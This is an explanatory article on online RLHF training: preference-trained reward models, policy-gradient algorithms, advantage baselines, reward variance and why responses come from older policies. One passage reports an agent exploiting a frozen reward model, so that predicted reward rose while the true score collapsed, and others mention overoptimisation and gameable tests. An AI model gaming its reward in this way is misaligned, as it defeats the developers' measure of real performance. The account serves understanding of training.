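# Online reinforcement learning from a preference-trained reward model, and why responses are sampled from an older policy

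## Policies, preference pairs and the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is helpful. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release.

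The responses used for each weight update usually come from a slightly older copy of the language model, because waiting for the newest copy leaves expensive hardware idle. The responses that people compared to train the reward model are often much older.

### Token probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the response so far, $y_{<t}$, the network computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

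$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this product to treat a language model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. The prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

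A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes compound. If an update raises the probability of every token by 1%, a 40-token summary becomes about 1.5 times as likely and a 1,000-token answer about 21,000 times as likely. Two copies of a model can therefore assign similar probabilities to each token but very different probabilities to a whole response.

The symbol $T$ above is the temperature, which the operator sets when generating text. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 turns an 80/20 choice between two tokens into roughly 88/12. The same weights at two temperatures are therefore two different policies, which matters later, when an algorithm needs the probability with which a policy generated a given response.

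Pretraining on web text produces a model that continues documents. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer instead. Developers collect prompts with good responses and keep training with the next-token loss from pretraining, but compute the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses to some 13,000 prompts.

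*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the imitation loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. The loss also rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations along with good ones. This weakness motivates the later stages of training. A comparison between two finished responses carries the information that the imitation loss lacks.

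### One prompt through the loop

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old man plans to cycle to the beach with a woman the next day on his first ever date, and asks for tips.

The loop starts with responses from the supervised model. That model's published summary of this post mentions the beach and a girl the poster met a few days ago, but leaves out that this is his first date. Suppose a second summary sampled from the same model includes the first date but omits the beach. A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. The two summaries and the label make up a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, so each reading of a prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

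Preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and researchers comparing summaries agreed at about the same rate.

The reward model begins as a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training raises the number for the preferred response relative to the other one, using a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons from their project. After training, they shifted the model's scores so that the posters' own summaries average zero.

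From here on, labellers no longer need to judge each response. The policy generates new summaries of the beach post, and the reward model gives each whole summary a single score. Suppose one summary scores 1.4 and another 0.3, and the expected score for this post is 0.9. Their advantages, meaning the score minus the expected score, are +0.5 and −0.6. The algorithm changes the policy's weights to make the first summary's tokens more probable and the second's less probable, in proportion to the advantages. A KL penalty limits this change by deducting more as the policy moves further from the supervised model.

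The cycle of generating, scoring and updating then repeats on other prompts. Ziegler and colleagues ran it for 2 million responses, which for their summarisation tasks meant about 3,900 batches of 512. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. After training, Stiennon and colleagues' largest policy wrote a summary of the beach post that included the first date, the cycling and the nerves. They picked that post because it is short, so it illustrates the loop but isn't evidence of how well it works.

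The loop predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the policy training, the comparisons and the fitting of the reward model all ran at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using 5,000 comparisons for matching a style and 60,000 for summarising. Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches, and their 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from summaries to instructions of every kind, and their labellers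 preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Three policies, and the difference between online and on-policy

Reinforcement learning starts with one set of weights, those of the supervised model. After the first update there are at least two, and a large training system uses several versions at once. These versions fill three roles, which need separate names. The last column of the table shows an example from a run that has made 1,000 updates and is about to train on responses from the previous version.

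| Policy | Role | When it changes | Version in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, $\pi_\theta$ | Receives the weight updates | At every update | 1,000 |
| Behaviour policy, $\mu$ | Generated the responses in the batch, with its own decoding settings | When the generating machines load newer weights | 999 |
| Reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Fixed point from which the KL penalty measures distance | Usually never during the run | 0 |

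The behaviour policy and the reference policy are both older copies of the current policy, but they serve unrelated purposes. The behaviour policy generates the responses, so every run has one, and it stays only slightly behind the current policy. The reference policy is used for the KL penalty and stays fixed as the current policy changes. Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning switch this penalty off, so some runs have no reference policy.

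The difference between the current and behaviour policies shows up token by token in the importance ratio. *COPC* (2026), a paper on correcting for old samples, defines it as

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. A ratio of 1 means that both policies give the token the same probability. At 1.2, the current policy is 20% more likely to produce it than the policy that did.

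A training run is online when the system generates and scores new responses as it proceeds, and offline when it learns from a fixed dataset. An online run is also on-policy if the responses come from exactly the current policy. Most large runs are online but not strictly on-policy.

*INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a language model, describes the simplest case. The generating machines use the initial weights $\theta_0$ to produce batch 0, and the trainer uses that batch to update the weights to $\theta_1$. While the trainer is working, the generating machines produce batch 1, also from $\theta_0$. In strictly on-policy training, they would wait for $\theta_1$. When the trainer starts on batch 1, it already holds $\theta_1$, so the responses are one update out of date, even though they were generated during the run rather than taken from a dataset assembled beforehand.

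That count of updates is the policy lag, also called staleness. *DORA* (2026), which describes another asynchronous training system, states it as a difference in version numbers and puts a ceiling $K$ on it:

$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

Here $v(\theta)$ is the version of the current policy and $v(w_i)$ is the version that generated response $i$. When $K=0$, training is on-policy. Responses within one batch can have different lags because some take longer to generate than others.

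Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Lambert describes algorithms as learning from on-policy data, but also reports that they commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, which is strictly off-policy after the first step. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) puts "online" and "off-policy" side by side in its subtitle, and says that even its on-policy settings do not strictly guarantee on-policy data. "Online" can also describe how human labels are collected. Ziegler and colleagues call a run online if people keep comparing new responses while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues accordingly describe their batches of labels as offline, although their policy generated new summaries throughout reinforcement learning.

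### Where an older policy enters

This second meaning of "online" points to a separate source of delay. An older policy generated the responses that the reward model is now scoring. The human comparisons used to fit the reward model also involved responses from an older policy, usually a much older one.

In the table's example, the batch comes from version 999 and the policy lag is 1. If all the preference pairs came from the supervised model, the reward model was trained on responses from version 0, a thousand updates before the current policy. Reducing the lag to zero would make the batch on-policy but would not change this thousand-update gap. InstructGPT was close to this situation. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons were between responses from supervised policies, with some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

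Policy lag comes from hardware scheduling and from taking several updates on one batch, so engineers can shorten it by loading new weights more often. Preference pairs become outdated because human labelling is slow and expensive. The algorithm can correct for policy lag by weighting each response by its importance ratio. This does not correct for outdated preference pairs, because the calculation uses the reward model's scores unchanged. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of summary, the ratio only adjusts the weight on a wrong score.

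*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) distinguishes between accounting for a changed policy in the weight update, which is standard practice in reinforcement learning, and accounting for it in reward modelling. The paper proposes to do the second by reweighting the old preference pairs. A more direct remedy is to have people compare responses from the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. The KL penalty also helps, because it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model was fitted.

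Researchers knew about the reward model's side of the problem before they applied RLHF to language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls for a reward model that stays accurate on states the agent has never visited, and includes an Atari run that shows why. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed. This is a single illustrative run, but the failure doesn't depend on policy lag, since a new agent can exploit a frozen reward model even when every sample comes from its current policy.

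### Preference rewards beside verifiable rewards

In language-model training, the reward for some prompts now comes from a program instead of a preference-trained reward model. The program checks the response by comparing its final answer with the known solution or by running its code against tests. This reward is called verifiable and needs no preference pairs. Lambert divides post-training, the work that follows pretraining, into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He places RLHF within preference tuning, where it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

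Developers combine the stages in different ways. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally verifiable rewards on around 10,000 prompts. The last stage of DeepSeek R1 combines verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general behaviour. Lambert describes several developers who, by 2026, train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. The makers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes, so the share of preference rewards in those models is not publicly known.

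Verifiable rewards are subject to only one of the two delays. The responses can still come from an old behaviour policy, but a check against a known answer does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the supervised model, though a weak test can be gamed in other ways. A run on mathematics problems with checked answers can therefore measure how much policy lag training tolerates, but not the effect of an outdated reward model. Lambert writes that asynchronous training emerged particularly with the turn to verifiable rewards, though RLHF systems use it too.

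## How preference data becomes a weight update

Fitting the reward model and updating the policy are separate stages of training, each with its own loss function and weights.

### From choices to scores

Labellers give choices, not numbers, so training a network that outputs a number requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. RLHF borrows one from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of response $y$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the score, then

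$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_0)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against". Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. Training looks for the reward model that makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities over all pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise. For one pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

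$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the labeller had picked the other summary, the loss would be $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. The gradient pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to 1 minus the predicted preference, which is 0.31 here. At a gap of 4 the strength would be only 0.02, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect on its weights.

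Disagreement between labellers keeps the reward gaps from growing without limit. If three quarters of labellers prefer one summary, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, where the predicted preference is 0.75. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the choices are, so a small improvement that every labeller notices produces a wider gap than a large one they disagree about.

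Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the difference:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt. Preference pairs therefore can't show whether a summary scoring 1.4 for one post is better than a summary scoring 0.9 for another. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero, a convention that changed no predictions. Scaling the scores does change predictions. For example, doubling a gap from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the predicted preference from 0.69 to 0.83.

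### What the policy is trained towards

With the reward model fixed, the second stage maximises the expected score minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from the current policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the policy makes every token of a response 1% more probable than the reference policy does, the penalty is 0.02 for a 40-token summary and 0.50 for a 1,000-token answer.

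This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, combining the score and the penalty under one logarithm gives

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a policy if its values summed to one over all responses. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

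The objective for the prompt then equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) states this result for any reward function.

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to the earlier summaries scoring 1.2 and 0.4. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by 69 to 31, the same split that the reward model predicts among labellers. At $\beta = 0.05$, it favours that summary by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about 9 million to 1. A weak penalty thus makes the optimum very sensitive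 to errors in the reward model. At $\beta = 0.05$, overrating a response by 0.1 makes it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times too likely relative to the others.

Computing $\pi^*$ directly in order to sample from it is infeasible, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation, an offline method, avoids computing $Z(x)$ because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can be fitted directly to the preference pairs. Online reinforcement learning keeps the reward model and uses it to move the policy towards $\pi^*$ in small steps.

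### The policy gradient

Each step needs the gradient of the objective, meaning the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that it rises fastest. Leave out the penalty for now and take a single prompt. The expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how probable each response is, but a given response keeps its score. Differentiating therefore affects only the probabilities:

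$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum runs over every possible response, so it is no more computable than $Z(x)$. Lambert gets around this with a standard identity. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

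The result is an average over responses from the policy, which a program can estimate from a few samples. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the last factor splits into one term per token:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward model supplies a single number, which scales the log-probability gradient of a response that the policy has already generated. No gradient passes through the reward model, so the same number typed in by hand would produce the same update. As an example of the scaling, the policy might choose between two tokens at one position, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. If it draws the first token, the gradient of that token's log-probability is +0.2 for its own raw score and −0.2 for the other's. A multiplier of 0.5 makes the update direction +0.1 and −0.1, and a multiplier of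 −0.5 reverses both signs.

Backpropagation can't continue directly from the reward model into the policy, because sampling produces whole tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts. The reward model therefore doesn't indicate which word produced the score. This is also why the same training code works for both preference rewards and verifiable rewards.

The KL penalty looks like an exception, because it contains $\log \pi_\theta$ and so depends on the weights. Differentiating it directly adds the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. That term is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

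$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A program can therefore subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score and treat the result as a fixed number.

The derivation requires the average to be over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the policy being updated. After one update, the old samples come from a slightly different distribution than the current policy's, so averaging them as before no longer estimates the current policy's gradient.

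### Baselines and advantages

The formula is correct on average but noisy in any one batch. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of a post, and they score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. All the scores are positive, so an update with the raw scores pushes up the probability of all four, including the worst. Better summaries get a stronger push, but this reliably favors them only over many batches. Adding 100 to every score would fit the preference data equally well and leave the expected gradient unchanged, but it would make the noise far worse.

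The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response. This doesn't change the average update, because the subtracted part averages to $b(x) \times 0$ by the same identity that removed the extra KL term. The usual baseline is the expected score for the prompt, which makes the multiplier the advantage. This choice only approximately minimizes variance, although *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as the baseline with the lowest variance. The exact minimum gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. The expected score has to be estimated, and algorithms differ mainly in how they do this.

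REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses per prompt and compares each with the average of the others. For the summary scoring 2.0, the others average 0.67, so its advantage is 1.33. For the one scoring 1.0, the others average exactly 1.0 and the advantage is 0. The two scoring 0.5 each have an advantage of −0.67. In general, with $K$ responses,

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} r_i = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

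where $\bar r$ is the average of all $K$ scores. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the estimate stays unbiased. Using $\bar r$ itself would shrink the expected gradient by a quarter when $K = 4$, which a larger learning rate can undo.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, also compares the responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The four scores have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The division gives prompts about the same influence whether their scores are widely spread or nearly identical. The Dr. GRPO variant omits it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses this variant with five responses per prompt and trains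 strictly on-policy, so the formula no longer needs the importance ratio or clipping and becomes the policy gradient with a group average as the baseline.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm, trains a separate network called a critic, which predicts the final reward at every token from the text so far. Suppose for simplicity that the beach summary, which scored 1.4 against an expected 0.9, has three tokens. The critic predicts 0.9 before the first token, 1.2 after it and 1.1 after the second. The changes are +0.3, −0.1 and, from the last prediction to the actual score, +0.3. They add up to 0.5, the advantage of the whole response. PPO can therefore credit individual tokens, whereas RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage.

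PPO's usual formula, generalised advantage estimation, adds the later changes to each token's own, with a weight $\lambda$ that shrinks with distance:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change at token $t$. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is its change of 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.5, the final score minus the critic's first prediction. A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but lets the critic's mistakes distort the gradient more. The critic also adds a lot of computation, since it is typically another large language model trained alongside the policy. PPO also clips the importance ratio to keep each update small.

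The three algorithms also apply the KL penalty at different points, as Lambert explains. The last column below uses the four summaries and omits the penalty.

| Algorithm | Baseline | KL penalty | Advantages for 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic's prediction at each token | Subtracted from each token's reward | 1.0, 0, −0.5, −0.5 at the first token, if the critic predicts 1.0 and $\lambda = 1$ |
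| RLOO | Average of the other responses | Summed over the response and subtracted from its score | 1.33, 0, −0.67, −0.67 |
| GRPO | Average of the group, then division by its standard deviation | Separate term in the loss | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |

### When the scores are nearly equal

If all four summaries had the same score, every advantage in the RLOO and GRPO rows would be zero and the prompt would teach the policy nothing. Near-ties cause a milder version of the same problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for a single prompt:

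$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\, L\, M \cdot \mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

$V(x)$ is the expected reward, $L$ the maximum response length, and $M$ a bound on how strongly the weights affect the network's raw token scores. When the standard deviation is small, so is the gradient, even if all the responses are bad. PPO has the same weakness. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve it, because it rescales the gradient of the batch as a whole, so prompts with a small standard deviation still contribute little. Higher learning rates and temperatures didn't solve it in the paper's experiments either. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped most. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

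A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly later. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ruled this out under certain conditions and concluded that training can be slow even with an accurate reward model. Researchers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A model that scored the four summaries 1.002, 1.001, 1.0005 and 1.0005 would order them perfectly, but their leave-one-out advantages would be a thousand times smaller than before.

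The theorem bounds the training time $t_g$ needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $g$:

$$t_g \ge \frac{\min\{1-e^{-g/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2M^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

The variance is that of the reward model's scores on responses from the initial policy $\pi_0$, averaged over the training prompts. The gain $g$ can be in either the reward model's score or the true reward it approximates. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The proof assumes scores between −1 and 1, a softmax policy, and exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. $M$ must hold throughout training, so in principle a network whose $M$ grew sharply could avoid the slowdown. The bound is only a lower limit on training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee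 fast progress. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning models, partly complements this result by showing that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

Another theorem in the 2025 paper compares two reward models. One orders every pair correctly but can make the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly. The other orders nearly every pair incorrectly but scores one very good response far above the rest, so the policy quickly learns to produce it. The theorem applies to a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable score, and it requires a weak KL penalty. It proves only that such reward models exist. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly.

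Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a simulated rater. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the initial policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They also made a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts. They then put all the reward models on a common scale and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO at $\beta = 0.05$. The table omits two of the five reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences.

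| Reward used in training | Variance on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on those responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to pairs from the initial policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Fitted half to those, half to UltraFeedback pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Fitted only to UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
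| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted reward models even worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, although ArmoRM was also the judge. This lead doesn't last, because with longer training on a fitted model the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, which is called overoptimisation.

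After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, and the paper notes that accuracy isn't always a bad sign. In a rerun with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41, while the combined measure stayed at 0.89. Variance is useful, but the evidence for using it alone is weaker than the 0.83 correlation suggests.

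Another limitation of the artificial model is that GRPO should largely undo its handicap. Shrinking all the scores for a prompt by the same factor also shrinks their standard deviation, so GRPO's advantages stay almost the same. GRPO wouldn't necessarily help a real reward model whose scores are close together because it can't distinguish the responses, since dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies the errors. Razin and colleagues give a similar warning about multiplying all rewards.

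The table also bears on outdated preference pairs. The reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses had about twice the variance on such responses as the one fitted only to UltraFeedback, so its typical gap between scores was about 1.4 times as wide. It also ordered those responses more accurately, despite doing worse on UltraFeedback. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked the two reward models in the wrong order. When the researchers had first fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback responses, however, the variances were nearly equal, at 0.755 and 0.746, though accuracy on the policy's own responses still differed, at 0.70 and 0.57.

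### One reward model, different policies

Because reward variance is measured on a policy's own responses, a reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. One reward model gives +1 to an excellent response A and −1 to everything else, and a second does the same for an equally good response B. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never B learns quickly with the first reward model. With the second, nearly all its responses score −1, so it barely changes. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A.

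The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The reward model that increased true reward the most varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true reward didn't increase correspondingly.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can stall even when the initial variance is high. In the paper's simplest setting, a response's raw score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the advantages of the best and mediocre responses are 1.8 and 1.6. The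 best response's raw score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. In the paper's simulations of this kind, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and then stays there for a long time, because nearly all its samples have a reward of 0.8.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy skips the detour and goes directly to the best response. With the probabilities above, this error cuts the initial variance from 0.32 to 0.04. Progress towards the best response can therefore be faster with lower variance, provided that the policy sometimes writes that response. The theorem about stalling assumes exact gradients and responses that share no features, so that raising the probability of one doesn't raise the probability of another. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, making one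 more likely can also make the other more likely.

Shang and colleagues also derive a better way to count a reward model's mistakes. They ignore cases where the reward model wrongly prefers a bad response to a good one but still scores the bad response below the policy's average, because the bad response then has a negative advantage and training usually makes it less likely anyway. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gains with ArmoRM. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

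Errors on responses that the initial policy almost never writes also do little harm at first, because each response's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability. The paper proves that such errors barely change the policy over a given training time if the initial probability of those responses is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as the training time grows.

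## Why responses are sampled from an older policy

After a single weight update, every response already generated comes from the previous version of the policy, even if the trainer hasn't used it yet. To stay strictly on-policy, a system would have to generate a batch, score it, make one update, discard the batch, load the new weights onto the machines that generate responses, and start again.

Generating new responses for every update is slow. Generation takes 50% to 80% of each training step according to *DORA*, and *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training system called ROLL Flash, puts the share above 70%. Developers therefore make several updates from each batch, or keep generating while the weights change. In both cases, some responses come from an older policy than the one being updated.

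Policy lag is the number of updates between the two policies, which is only a rough guide to how much the policy has changed. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term policy drift for the distance between the two policies' token probabilities. Ten small updates can cause less drift than one large one, so the same lag can come with different amounts of drift in runs with different learning rates or batch sizes.

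### Several updates from one batch

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues generated 512 responses at a time and split them at random into eight mini-batches of 64, each of which produced one update. The first update used responses from the current policy. By the eighth, the weights had changed seven times since generation, so the last 64 responses had a lag of seven updates. The average lag across all eight mini-batches was 3.5. The run of 256,000 responses took 500 rounds of generation and produced 4,000 updates.

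The run could have avoided the lag in two ways while using the same number of responses. It could have made one update on all 512 responses in each round, which would have given a less noisy gradient but only 500 updates. Or it could have generated 64 responses before each update, which would have kept all 4,000 updates on-policy but required 4,000 rounds of generation. A round of 64 can take nearly as long as a round of 512, because a machine writes many responses in parallel and each round lasts until the longest response is finished.

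InstructGPT's trainer used each response once, but other projects go over the same batch more than once. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, describes two passes over each batch. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) describes four passes with smaller mini-batches. All three projects used PPO with batches of 512 responses.

| Source | Mini-batch | Passes | Updates per batch | Lag at the last update |
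|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | 256 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 64 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 32 | 4 | 64 | 63 |

The run in the last row made about 10,000 updates from 80,000 responses. That is 2.5 times as many updates as InstructGPT made, from less than a third as many responses. Each extra update helps less, because the policy has already learned most of what it can from those responses in the first three passes, and by the fourth pass the responses are even older.

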